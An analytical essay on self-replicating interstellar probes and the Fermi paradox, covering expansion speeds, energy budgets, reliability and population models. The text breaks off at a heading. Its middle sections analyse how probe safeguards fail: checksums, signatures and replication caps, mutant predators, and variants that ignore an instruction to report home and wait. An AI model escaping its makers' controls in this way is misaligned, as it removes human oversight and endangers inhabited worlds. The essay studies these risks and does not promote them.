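The row with hops of 100 light-years follows the scheme in Barlow (2012), *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*. Because the hops are so long, the front moves at ten-elevenths of the ships' speed. The physicist Gregory Matloff expects a speed of 0.001c from an aluminium sail 20 nanometres thick that first swings close to the Sun, according to Centauri Dreams. The 500-year building time comes from Robert Freitas's design in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980), where most of that time is spent collecting fuel.

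The formula assumes that suitable stars lie in straight lines and that every hop succeeds, so a real front would be somewhat slower. It is only a rough guide in the slowest case, because the stars drift past one another at similar speeds. Hart's figure of 650,000 years for ships at 0.1c, which writers still repeat, leaves out building time.

### Eternity in six hours

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what it would take to reach other galaxies as well. They use exploratory engineering, which means working out what future engineers could build within known physics. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and that machines can take over any task people can do.

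"Eternity in Six Hours" begins with the energy supply, a Dyson swarm built from Mercury. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere with the radius of its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equal to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Most of it would go into mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines. Construction would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the power would launch material into space. Five years later, that material would be in orbit as new collectors, which would turn a third of the sunlight they catch into power for more mining.

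The preprint's assumptions imply a doubling time for this loop, though the preprint does not state one. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of panels supplies 3 gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes to lifting material off the planet. Each kilogram needs 9 megajoules to escape, so the panels can lift 33 kilograms a second, or about 5 billion kilograms in five years. Half of that material makes roughly 670 square kilometres of collectors. Allowing for the five-year delay, growth settles at one doubling every eight or nine months.

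In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of the mass in the last four years. The simpler calculation here gives about 35 years. Either making the equipment ten times less efficient or spending ten years instead of five on each batch of collectors would increase that to about 60 years. The exact inputs therefore matter little as long as the machines can make everything they need to continue. Armstrong (2018), in *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, calls this "the main assumption".

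The preprint mentions the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core but underestimates the problem of heat. Pulling the planet apart takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If a tenth as much ended up as heat on the planet, its surface would need about 1,300 years to radiate it away at 1,000 kelvin. The machines could remove some of the heat by ejecting material while it is hot, and they could do the processing in orbit, but 31 years still looks too short for a whole planet. Armstrong thinks builders would more likely use large asteroids and thinner mirrors. A delay of a thousand years or so is negligible compared with the millions of years that a crossing takes.

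The next step is the probe. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and its manipulator arms. Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, from Freitas's design, and their argument for going so much lower is that an acorn weighs about a gram and builds an oak. Fixed launchers on the swarm, such as a long row of electromagnetic coils, would fire the probes off, so that they need fuel only for stopping. The launch mass is

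m₀ = m₁ × exp[ artanh(v/c) / (u/c) ],

where m₁ is the mass that arrives, v is the speed to be lost, u is the speed of the rocket's exhaust and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. A fusion rocket with u = 0.084c has to start with about 450,000 times the mass it delivers if it is to stop from 0.8c. The 30-gram replicator therefore leaves home as a 14-tonne probe, which they round up to 15.

Dust is the main danger on the way. "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that a probe can survive the equivalent of a grenade blast, about 800 kilojoules, which is the energy of a grain weighing a billionth of a gram at 0.99c. The number of probes needed for one to get through is exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the most distant reachable galaxies, this number is 31, and the plan is to send 40.

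| Braking method | Launch speed | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Swarm output needed, 30 g replicator | Swarm output needed, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5c | 35 t | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8c | 15 t | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
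| None | 0.99c | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probes without rockets rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to the most distant galaxies. The six hours in the title refers to the fusion case, which needs the most energy of the four. That figure assumes a swarm that uses a third of the Sun's light and launchers that waste half the energy they receive.

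The arithmetic is correct apart from small errors that don't affect the conclusion. The text gives the longest distance as 4.09 megaparsecs instead of gigaparsecs. One entry for kinetic energy is ten times too high, though the total that follows from it is right. The quoted density of galaxies gives about 10 percent fewer targets than the text lists.

The physical assumptions matter more, because the results depend exponentially on two of them. Halving the exhaust speed of the fusion rocket would square the ratio of launch mass to payload. The launch would then take about 300 years instead of six hours, or about 5 billion years with the 500-tonne replicator. Ten times as much dust would raise the number of probes needed for each of the farthest galaxies from 31 to about 7 × 10¹⁴. In Muehlhauser's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), Sandberg says critics should look for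 limits on rocket efficiency or on how small a replicator can be.

The preprint seems too pessimistic in warning that so much dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies around our own. So does the differently worded version that Muehlhauser quotes, which adds "without shielding methods". By Sandberg's figures in the interview, single probes could reach the whole local supercluster, 33 megaparsecs across, even if dust were 36 times denser than assumed.

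### The same sums for one galaxy

Filling the Milky Way is much easier than reaching other galaxies, because the probes can travel slowly. The same fusion rocket needs a launch mass only 3.3 times its payload to stop from 0.1c. Sending a 500-tonne replicator to each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars would take 1.9 × 10³² joules, about five weeks of the swarm's output. Filling the galaxy also doesn't require the 30-gram replicator, which is the most doubtful part of the intergalactic plan.

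Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending probes to nearly every star at once instead of in short hops. In the front formula, this makes the hop length h as large as the galaxy, so building time is added only two or three times and nearly all of the crossing time is flight. At 0.1c, the crossing takes about a million years instead of 6 million. Probes are also copied for only two or three generations instead of thousands, so copying errors have fewer chances to accumulate. This weakens Hanson's argument that competition among colonists selects for the greediest expanders, because that process needs many generations.

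But some probes would then have to work after a million years in space. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that dust can be a few million times denser inside the galaxy than outside it, which cuts the safe range of an unshielded probe near the speed of light to about a thousand parsecs, or 3,300 light-years. Going slower helps, since a probe at 0.1c can survive a grain about 1,200 times heavier than one at 0.99c can. A probe could also fly above the disc, where there is less dust. Sandberg thinks shielding would work too, but the analysis behind this was informal and unpublished at the time.

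Calculations like these show that machines could fill a galaxy without breaking any known physical law, and that the energy needed is small for anyone who already has a swarm. They can't show that anyone will do it. Armstrong and Sandberg do not expect a whole society to devote itself to such a project, but the launch would need so little of the available energy that a small group could carry it out alone, perhaps space enthusiasts, a religious movement or people fleeing their rulers.

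Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that civilisations in more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. They take our survival as evidence against machines that destroy young civilisations, since sending probes everywhere takes so few resources that such machines would miss very few. Only a surviving species can make this observation, which weakens the evidence, but they add that survivors should find themselves somewhere unusual, and Earth seems ordinary.

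### Machines that copy themselves

These calculations assume machines that can reproduce. Nobody has yet built one that can copy itself starting from raw rock, though few people think it impossible. Freitas wrote in 1980 that there was little disagreement among cyberneticians that such machines were possible in principle, and *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) counts life as the proof. But life is an imperfect guide, because a bacterium grows in water with its nutrients already dissolved, while a probe on an asteroid would have to refine metals and make electronics.

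Barlow expects the first self-replicating probe to be a collection of machines. Robots would prospect and dig, and a slow assembler would turn the material into components for a large factory that builds the next set. Freitas's version weighs about 10 million tonnes, including fuel. Barlow thinks the AI would need great skill within narrow limits, such as judging what an asteroid is made of, but not human initiative.

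The main difficulty is closure, the share of its own parts that a system can make. A 500-tonne replicator with 99 percent closure still needs 5 tonnes of parts from home for each copy, so a probe carrying 50 tonnes of spares can give rise to at most ten copies in total. Ivliev's suggestion that partial copying would be enough works in the solar system, where supply ships can follow, and perhaps for a few neighbouring stars. An expansion that takes thousands of hops between stars needs almost complete closure, or spare parts that weigh almost nothing.

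Ellery is the most active advocate, and his printed motors and circuits are among the few pieces of hardware in this field. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls self-replication a near-term capability for humanity and argues that machines could build nuclear reactors on the Moon from lunar materials, modelled on Britain's early Magnox stations. He doubts that large language models are the right kind of AI for the job, because they lack senses and limbs to connect them to the physical world, and prefers systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols. A 2019 conference abstract, *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, describes work towards printing entire robotic machines from extraterrestrial resources.

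But "near-term" is Ellery's own forecast. Sandberg, who is sympathetic to the idea, told Muehlhauser in 2014 that the field needed better designs with closure, since the standard reference was still NASA's 1980 design for a lunar factory.

Nobody has tested reliability over the necessary times either. The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, have worked for almost half a century, but a 10-light-year hop at 0.01c takes 1,000 years. If probes break down at random after 100 years on average, the chance that one survives the trip is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. With an average life of 1,000 years, the chance is 37 percent. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes* (2013) assumes that skilled engineers would build probes that can repair themselves. This is reasonable, but self-repair requires much of the same technology as self-replication. Reliability is also a reason to want faster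 ships, even where they barely speed up the front. At 0.1c the same hop takes 100 years, and 37 percent of probes with an average life of 100 years would arrive.

### Patchy and slow expansion

The front formula assumes that every colony sends out more probes. Geoffrey Landis, a NASA scientist, dropped that assumption in a model he first presented in 1993, based on percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through a porous solid. *Upper limits on the probability of an interstellar civilization arising* (2015) describes the model as a cubic grid of stars, each with six neighbours, in which a settled system either colonises all its neighbours, with probability p, or never colonises any.

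If p is low, the expansion dies out. A new colony has at most five unsettled neighbours, so p must be above one-fifth for it to have more than one colonising successor on average. Because colonies also compete for the same stars, the threshold on this grid is higher, at about 0.31. Above it the expansion can go on for ever, but it leaves gaps. With p at one-third, for example, there is a (2/3)⁶ chance, or about 9 percent, that none of a star's six neighbours would send out colonists, in which case the star is never settled. Landis suggested that the Earth might be in such a gap, in a galaxy that others have largely settled.

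The gaps depend heavily on how far the colonists can travel. Hair and Hedman, whose work *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014) reviews, also allowed diagonal moves, which gives each star up to 26 neighbours. The chance that all 26 stay at home is about 1 in 38,000. Barlow counts some 15,000 stars within 100 light-years of Earth, and adds that colonies in radio contact would notice an unexplored region and send more probes there. The gaps also depend on every decision being permanent. If each stay-at-home colony had a 0.1 percent chance per thousand years of changing its mind, half would have done so after 700,000 years. Colonies might also die out, and neighbours could then resettle their stars. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox* leaves open whether gaps would survive these changes.

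Percolation seems a better model of societies that decide independently than of machines that follow a common program. If the machines all have the same instructions, either all of them continue or all of them stop. Landis's gaps could still arise if a large share of probes failed and their neighbours could not compensate.

Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum raised a different objection in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009). They argued from human experience on Earth that rapid growth may not be sustainable. Civilisations that grow exponentially would use up their resources and collapse, leaving only those that grow slowly or not at all. The galaxy could then contain other civilisations even though none has filled it.

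This is a strong objection to a galaxy full of fast-growing economies, but an expansion front does not need fast growth. On Barlow's estimate, a factory and 10,000 probes would use up at most a handful of minor planets and comets in each system, and the colony could stop growing once it had sent its probes. Even if every colony waited 100,000 years before sending probes on, a front with hops of 10 light-years would cross the galaxy in a billion years. For the crossing to take as long as the galaxy has existed, the average wait would have to be about a million years. Unsustainable growth can therefore explain an unfilled galaxy only if most colonies collapse, or give up for good, before they have founded others, which would put the expansion below Landis's threshold.

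## Replication theory and simulation: whether the copies stay under control

Machines would have to copy themselves at least 10¹¹ times to put a probe at every star in the galaxy, and nearly all of that copying would happen too far from home for anyone to correct a mistake. This danger underlies Sagan and Newman's reply to Tipler, *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). They argued that because runaway copies could consume the galaxy, a prudent civilisation would not build such probes and would destroy any it found. If so, the absence of probes may only mean that other civilisations are careful.

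If they were right, machines would be more dangerous than Tipler supposed, but less likely to arrive. Their argument holds only if copying would get out of control and everyone who could start it would see the danger and hold back.

### Doubling and distance

Suppose a machine of a million kilograms builds one copy of itself, then both build another, and so on. The galaxy's stars weigh about 2 × 10⁴¹ kilograms, or 2 × 10³⁵ times as much as the machine, so the machines would match that mass after about 117 doublings. At one doubling every 17,000 years, this would take about 2 million years. The exact masses have little effect on the number of doublings. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator would need only 25 more, and million-kilogram machines that could use planets but not stars would need about ten fewer.

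The rate of doubling matters more, and Sagan and Newman assumed much faster copying than Tipler did, according to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012). Assuming a constant rate also ignores travel time. The first 80 or so doublings would use up a mass equal to the Sun's, and the other 37 would have to be spread across 100 billion stars. By then most machines would have no material left, and only those at the expansion front would find more. As Barlow points out, the volume a front has covered grows with the cube of time at first, then with the square once the front has crossed the thickness of the galactic disc. After that, each doubling takes 41 percent as long as the whole expansion up to that point. If the whole expansion took 6 million years, the last doubling would take about 1.8 million years instead of 17,000.

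So 2 million years is probably too short, but a few million more would make little difference to a galaxy that is billions of years old. Travel time also gives no protection within a single planetary system. A million-kilogram machine would match the mass of all the Sun's planets after 71 doublings. That would take about 36,000 years at 500 years per doubling, or about 50 years at the eight or nine months per doubling implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury.

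### What a checksum can catch

Tipler had already conceded that probes might mutate. According to Keith Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, he answered that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and prevent any mutant from ever operating. Wiley suggests that a checksum, a short number calculated from a whole program, might be enough. A new probe would recalculate the checksum from its own copy of the program and would not start if the result was wrong.

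A 256-bit checksum has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a random error has about a 10⁻⁷⁷ chance of leaving it unchanged. Over 10¹¹ copies, the chance of even one undetected error is at most about 10⁻⁶⁶. The Nadj family argued in their letter to Physics Today that an infallible copying system would need infinite energy, so the safeguard that stops probes from eating one another must eventually fail. However, copying doesn't have to be infallible, because each extra bit in the checksum halves the chance of missing an error and takes almost no extra resources.

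Wiley also compares the probes with the human body, whose cells divide about 10¹⁶ times in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of copies needed to fill the galaxy with probes. He infers that the risk of a galactic "cancer" is at most about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. A person's risk is roughly 40 percent in rich countries, which puts the galactic risk at no more than about 4 in a million. The comparison assumes that building a probe from rock goes wrong no more often than cell division, but nobody has data on that. Runaway probes could also keep spreading through the galaxy, unlike a tumour, which dies with its host.

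The figure of 10⁻⁷⁷ applies only to random changes in a stored program, and only if the checker works. Suppose one copy in a million has a corrupted program and, independently, one in a million has a checker that approves everything. Then one copy in 10¹² has an undetected error, and among 10¹¹ copies the chance of at least one such error is about 10 percent. Most corrupted programs would fail to run, which lowers the risk. A second independent checker would reduce the 10 percent chance to one in ten million, but not if both checkers had the same flaw.

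A checksum also can't detect a fault in the original design, because every copy reproduces the fault exactly. A probe that has to work with unfamiliar asteroids must change its own memory as it learns. A checksum that covers this memory will reject useful lessons as errors, but leaving the memory unchecked could let the probe's goals shift undetected.

A checksum also does not prevent deliberate edits, because whoever changes the program can calculate a matching checksum. A digital signature would be better protection because only the holder of a secret key can produce one, as long as nobody steals the key and the probe cannot rebuild its checker without the signature test. Barlow wants colonies to receive updates from home but concedes that this would make them more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses.

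To limit the damage, he suggests sending most stars only a survey craft that cannot reproduce, which would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000. He also suggests that the colonies nearest Earth ask Earth every century whether to continue. After 1,000 years without a yes, they would order all the other colonies to stop building probes. This default is sensible because the expansion would stop if its makers died out or lost interest.

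Ellery has proposed a cap on the number of times a line of probes can replicate, as Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* reports. He models it on the Hayflick limit, the number of times an ordinary human cell can divide before it stops, usually 40 to 60. If every million-kilogram probe made two copies and then stopped working, the fortieth generation would weigh about 10¹⁸ kilograms, less than a thousandth of the asteroid belt. But the cap would also limit exploration, since 40 hops of 10 light-years reach only 400 light-years. The counter that enforces the cap could also fail, and a probe with a broken counter would leave more descendants than the others, much as cancer cells get past the Hayflick limit and keep dividing.

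### Biological bias

More generally, Wiley criticizes Sagan and Newman for what he calls biological bias. He says people grant for the sake of argument that a machine could be intelligent, then raise objections that make sense only if it is stupid. A probe at least as clever as a human should notice that one of its offspring is badly abnormal. He proposes that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans spreading through the galaxy like a cancer, we shouldn't fear that probes will either.

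The test helps counter the assumption that machines must blindly repeat a bad instruction. But it assumes that the probes would be wise, which is what needs to be shown. A brilliant machine could recognise that its offspring had different goals and still have no reason to stop them, if its own goals had changed too. It is also easier to imagine humans failing the test than Wiley suggests, since settlers have often displaced the people and animals they found.

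Wiley thinks the two sides imagine different builders. Sagan and Newman imagine a civilisation slightly ahead of ours that recklessly adds self-replication to a simple spacecraft, while Tipler's supporters imagine one thousands of years ahead that sends out highly intelligent probes to explore. He is probably right, but this supports Sagan and Newman more than he acknowledges, because every advanced civilisation was once only slightly ahead of ours and could have carelessly launched self-replicating probes then. Barlow, who otherwise sides with Wiley, thinks it might be desirable to limit the probes' intelligence. Less intelligent probes would be less able to defeat their safeguards, but also less able to notice that something had gone wrong.

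Sagan and Newman's warning is strongest against probes instructed to copy themselves without limit. A probe that builds ten copies, explores its system and then stops would never consume the galaxy if it worked as intended. The danger is that the instruction to stop might change, or that someone might leave it out.

### Copying errors in the hardware

*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) distinguishes errors in information, which engineers can correct with redundant data, from physical errors, such as a worn bearing or a badly cut gear, which require measurement, feedback and testing. The biologist Axel Kowald proposed an explanation of the Fermi paradox based on such physical errors.

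Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, compares the machine tools in a probe's factory to ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in living cells. Ribosomes contain proteins, so a faulty ribosome helps to build the next ones. Mathematical models from the 1970s show that if accuracy is below a threshold, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses. Above the threshold, where healthy cells normally are, the error rate settles at a stable level. Kowald argues that the machine tools face the same problem and could fail even if the software never changed.

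He illustrates this with a toy model in which the condition of a probe after n generations is S = qⁿ, where q is the fraction of its function that survives each copying. The time to build the next probe is

T = k / (S − S_d),

where S_d is the level at which replication fails and k sets the overall speed. He chose q = 0.95, S_d = 0.1 and k = 425, which makes the first replication take 500 years. The stars are 5 light-years apart and the probes travel at 0.01c. The first 100 light-years take 29,000 years, and the next 100 take another 114,000. Replication fails at the 45th generation, which limits the expansion to about 225 light-years. Perfect copies would have covered that distance in 45,000 years.

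The limit depends heavily on the assumed 5 percent loss and on the number of generations. To cross 100,000 light-years in hops of 5 light-years, probes would have to keep the loss per copy to about 0.01 percent, or to 0.2 percent with Barlow's hops of 100 light-years. With the two or three generations in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, even a 5 percent loss would leave the last probes at about 86 percent of full function.

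The model also has no threshold above which errors stop accumulating, although Kowald accepts that probes could avoid this accumulation. Human industry seems to be above such a threshold, since people have used machine tools to build more accurate ones for more than two centuries. A probe could also measure its parts against the wavelength of light, which is the same at every star.

Kowald's main reply is that nobody would bother to build such a good probe. He argues that living engineers would sacrifice accuracy for speed because they want results within their lifetimes, which he puts at a few thousand years at most. But he sketched the curve for this trade-off rather than calculating it from an actual design. His argument also assumes mortal biological builders. It is weakest for machine intelligences, which would have good reason to give up speed for accuracy if they expected to exist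 for millions of years.

In Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), a metallurgist suspects that probes would fail because they could not carry out every step from ore to finished part, and because their materials would age during 10,000 years or more in space. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a calculation, but it addresses damage between replications, which neither a checksum nor Kowald's model covers.

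### Probes that eat other probes

Faulty copies that still worked might attack the rest. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005, much as the Nadj family had, that some probes would mutate into predators, which might keep the total number down. Wiley objects that predators could not catch prey moving away from them at the same speed. A predator that arose east of the home star would never overtake the probes heading west. It could stop probes from reaching the region behind it, which he calls a predator shadow, but only predators on every side could contain the whole expansion.

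Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, put the idea into a simulation. He placed 500 stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the galactic centre, and joined them with the shortest network of links that connects them all. At each star, the number of prey probes R and the number of predators P, both in thousands, follow

dR/dt = b_R R (1 − R/K) − d_R R P

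dP/dt = b_P P R − d_P P,

plus terms for probes that arrive and leave. These are the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits, with a limit K on the number of prey a star can support. The birth rates are b_R and b_P, and the death rates are d_R and d_P. In the basic run b_R = 0.6, d_R = 1.333, K = 20, b_P = 1 and d_P = 1, with time in millions of years. One star starts with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators, and the rest start empty.

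| What Forgan changed | Range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all stars alike | – | Oscillations die away and both populations become steady |
| Far less travel between stars | A millionth of the basic rate | Irregular for 200–400 million years, then similar steady numbers |
| Prey growth rate differs by star | 0.5 to 2.0 | Oscillations continue, with a main period of 8.8 million years |
| Prey limit differs by star | 5,000 to 30,000 | Weaker oscillations with no clear period |
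| Travel rate differs by star | A tenth to all of the basic rate | Stars have different periods, but predators and prey oscillate together overall |

Large numbers of prey survived in every run, and Forgan concluded that predators cannot explain why we see no probes. Setting both equations to zero for the basic run, and ignoring travel, gives 1,000 prey and about 430 predators per star. Predation therefore removes 95 percent of the 20,000 prey each star could support, but still leaves a large number.

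However, the number of surviving probes follows directly from the model's inputs. At equilibrium R = d_P/b_P, so predators that could live on a ten-thousandth as many prey would leave one probe for every ten stars. Nobody knows the true ratio, and a different one could clearly change the result. Forgan's prey also take more than a million years to double, although Freitas's factory could build a copy in 500 years. Forgan acknowledges that his model also keeps the stars in fixed positions, assumes raw material never runs out, and doesn't let predators eat each other. He expects none of these simplifications to change the result.

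His predators also starve without prey. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, consider this unrealistic, because a probe that had lost the ability to recognise its relatives would probably still know how to mine asteroids. They allow the mutants to use raw material as well as other probes, and let a small share of the originals mutate continuously. With their example values, the mutants increase at a rate of at least 0.75 per unit of time, however few originals are left. The originals decline once the mutant population passes about 2, in the model's arbitrary units, and then die out. The mutants keep growing exponentially, at a rate not much below that of unmutated probes.

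This result weakens the hope that runaway probes would limit themselves. The galaxy would fill almost as fast as before, but with machines that the original makers did not design, and Chen and colleagues expect new mutants to replace old ones repeatedly. However, their model leaves out space and treats all the probes as one mixed population. If we add Wiley's point about distance, the originals would probably survive along most of the front while mutants took over behind it. Probes that followed their instructions might then reach a living world long before probes that did not.

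Chen and colleagues also advise against a "kill" code that disables a probe when it no longer recognises its relatives. If one system controlled both recognition and feeding, a single mutation could damage both and produce a predator that ate only the original probes. The population would then rise and fall instead of growing. Chen and colleagues want the number of probes to keep growing, even if the probes are mutants. A civilisation worried about runaway copies would have a reason to favour the code, because the predator would hold their numbers down.

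### Evolution among simple machines

Replicators might be dangerous without any intelligence. Natural selection requires only copies that vary, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of descendants. One reader commenting on *Science Fiction and the Probe* at Centauri Dreams argues that unintelligent machines would be "quite harmless" because they could not be malicious, but locusts do damage without malice. Another reader compares the probes to tame animals, which stay tame only because people keep selecting the tame ones, and nobody would be doing that between the stars.

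Selection would work against instructions that protect living worlds. Barlow proposes that a probe which finds complex life should report home, and perhaps do nothing else until it gets an answer. A variant that ignored this rule would have more material and could start building at once. Suppose a system supports 1,000 probes, and the variant leaves 1 percent more descendants per generation. If it survived its first few generations, when most new variants disappear by chance, it would take over after about 1,400 generations, or 700,000 years at 500 years per generation.

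Selection at the expansion front would favour speed, much as Hanson argued for colonists. A lineage that halved the time it took to build copies would soon reach every new star first, regardless of how else it had changed.

There are good objections to this. Reliable checks would leave hardly any inherited variation for selection to work on. Most random changes to a computer program break it, whereas living things have evolved to tolerate small changes. Evolution would also have little time if the front crossed the galaxy in Barlow's 1,000 generations, which laboratory bacteria go through in about five months. Machines less intelligent than humans would be easier for a technological civilisation to fight, though that would not help a world whose inhabitants had not yet developed technology.

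The objection about time fails once the machines have settled, because they wear out and have to be replaced. If each of 10¹¹ systems replaced one replicator every thousand years for a billion years, there would be 10¹⁷ copies. Keeping the expected number of undetected, working mutants below one would require a rate of such errors below 10⁻¹⁷ per copy. A checksum easily achieves that for random changes to the program, but it is doubtful that engineers could guarantee it for failures caused by worn checkers, learned goals or deliberate edits. Probes that permanently stopped copying after exploring a system would avoid the problem, and a superintelligence that copied itself faithfully and policed its copies might avoid it too.

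### Whether everyone would refrain

Even if copying is as dangerous as Sagan and Newman feared, someone might still start it. The space analyst Morris Jones agrees with them that extraterrestrials could come to fear such machines and avoid deploying them, according to Space Daily's *Are Self Replicating Starships Practical*. Forgan doubts that a ban would hold, because civilisations are not unified in purpose. Once the technology is good enough, a few people could launch a fleet against everyone else's wishes. Hart raised the same objection to the idea that all civilisations prefer to stay at home. The objection is weaker if civilisations are rare, since a handful might all happen to be careful.

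Civilisations that didn't trust the ban could destroy others' probes as a back-up. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) imagines a cautious civilisation that builds hunters, designed to mutate very slowly, to wipe out both the replicators and their makers. But hunters could keep up with an exponentially growing population only by replicating themselves, so the civilisation would be releasing the kind of machine it feared.

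## Population models: how often expanding civilisations arise

Even if most civilisations never build self-replicating probes, a few exceptions could fill the universe given enough time. Several researchers have tried to estimate how common these exceptions are. They have little evidence except that humans exist 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang and that astronomers have found no sign of an expanding civilisation. Their models cover many galaxies at once, because a civilisation that can cross one galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the age of the universe, could continue to the next.

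### Bubbles in a phase transition

In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), Olson, a physicist at Boise State University, modelled expanding civilisations with the mathematics that cosmologists use for phase transitions. When water boils, bubbles of steam form at random places, grow and merge until no water is left. In Olson's model, civilisations also begin at random places, and each fills a growing sphere of galaxies.

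The appearance rate f is the number of expanding civilisations that begin in a given volume in a given time. The front speed v is how fast each civilisation's sphere grows. The saturation time T is the delay between the arrival of the first probes in a region and the point when their builders have visibly changed the matter there.

If spheres start at random and an average of N of them would cover any given point, the chance that none covers it is e⁻ᴺ. The filled fraction of space at time t is therefore

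1 − exp( −∫₀ᵗ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′ ),

where V(t′, t) is the volume that a civilisation beginning at time t′ has filled by time t. If space did not expand, f were constant and T were zero, each volume would be (4π/3)v³(t − t′)³ and the filled fraction would be

1 − exp( −(π/3) f v³ t⁴ ).

Suppose the fronts move at half the speed of light and the process has run for 5 billion years. With distance in billions of light-years and time in billions of years, (π/3)v³t⁴ is about 82. Half of space is full when the origin rate f times 82 equals ln 2, or 0.69, so f is about 0.0085. That is one origin per 118 cubic billion light-years per billion years. A cube of that volume would be almost 5 billion light-years on a side, so expanding civilisations can be extremely rare and still fill half of space.

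Because filling depends on the fourth power of time, it happens fairly suddenly. At the same rate, only 4 percent of space is full after 2.5 billion years and 97 percent after 7.5 billion.

The real universe expands, and planets had to form before civilisations could arise. Olson allows for both, with hardly any origins before about 7.5 billion years after the Big Bang. In his main example, the fronts move at 0.5c, T is 100 million years and the rate is about one origin per 100 cubic billion light-years per billion years, which makes the universe 88 percent full today. The static formula is a good rough guide, giving 86 percent for the 6.25 billion years since origins became common.

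The filled fraction depends on f × v³, so expansion speed matters far more than how common the civilisations are. Civilisations that expand at 0.01c would have to be 125,000 times as common as those that expand at 0.5c to fill as much space. A large majority that stays at home or spreads slowly would therefore make little difference to which civilisations end up with most of the galaxies.

The model does not distinguish between machine and biological expanders. Olson writes of "life", but he relies on self-replicating spacecraft and thinks it unlikely that advanced civilisations would merely settle Earth-like planets with improved humans. He also allows that an accidental AI catastrophe could start an expansion. The model would count one origin whether the machines had destroyed their makers or been sent out by them on purpose. Population models therefore provide some information about arrival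 and foreclosure, but almost none about how often displacement happens.

### Why fast expanders are rarely visible

The warning time before a front arrives is proportional to the distance it has come. If the front started a billion light-years away, the warning time is 1 billion years at 0.5c but about 10 million years at 0.99c.

The saturation time can be long enough to eliminate any advance warning. If nothing looks different until 100 million years after the expansion begins, a front travelling at 0.99c from a billion light-years away would arrive about 90 million years before anyone at the target could see a change at its origin, so the inhabitants would first learn of the expansion from the probes.

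Faster expansion also reduces the number of places from which an expander could be visible to us. Of the civilisations that started expanding at a given time in the past, we can see only those close enough for their light to have reached us but too far away for their expansion front to have done so. In static space, they lie within a sphere around us whose radius is proportional to c, but outside an inner sphere whose radius is proportional to the expansion speed v. The region between the two spheres makes up 1 − (v/c)³ of the larger sphere's volume, which is 87.5 percent at 0.5c, 27 percent at 0.9c and 3 percent at 0.99c.

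In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, Olson (2015) calculated what we should expect to see in 81 scenarios. The scenarios combine nine front speeds, three models of when intelligent life can arise, and three assumptions about whether humans arose at the average time or late, compared with all human-stage civilisations that ever arise in untouched galaxies. If humans are late, expanding civilisations must already fill much of the universe, since later civilisations are running out of untouched galaxies to arise in.

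The table gives his expected numbers of visible expanders for the model without galaxy-wide catastrophes. The filled share follows from the same figures.

| Humanity's arrival | Space filled today | Visible at 0.1c | At 0.3c | At 0.5c | At 0.7c | At 0.9c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3% | 35 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.066 | 0.013 |
| One standard deviation late | 36% | 450 | 16 | 3.2 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
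| Two standard deviations late | 82% | 1,700 | 60 | 12 | 3.2 | 0.61 |

An expected number of 0.61 means a 54 percent chance of seeing none, so seeing none would not be surprising if the fronts moved at 0.9c, even with four-fifths of space already full. Slow expansion would be much easier to detect, and Olson thinks observations have probably already ruled out the slow cases in the bottom row.

The most extreme example in Olson's earlier work has probes moving at 0.94c and a saturation time of 800 million years. The universe is then 98.8 percent full, yet the filled regions are visible from only 2.5 percent of the unfilled part. Space expands between the probes' arrival and the visible change, so the visible boundary can move outward faster than light. This breaks no physical law, because the probes travel slower than light and each region changes independently.

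### The grabby model

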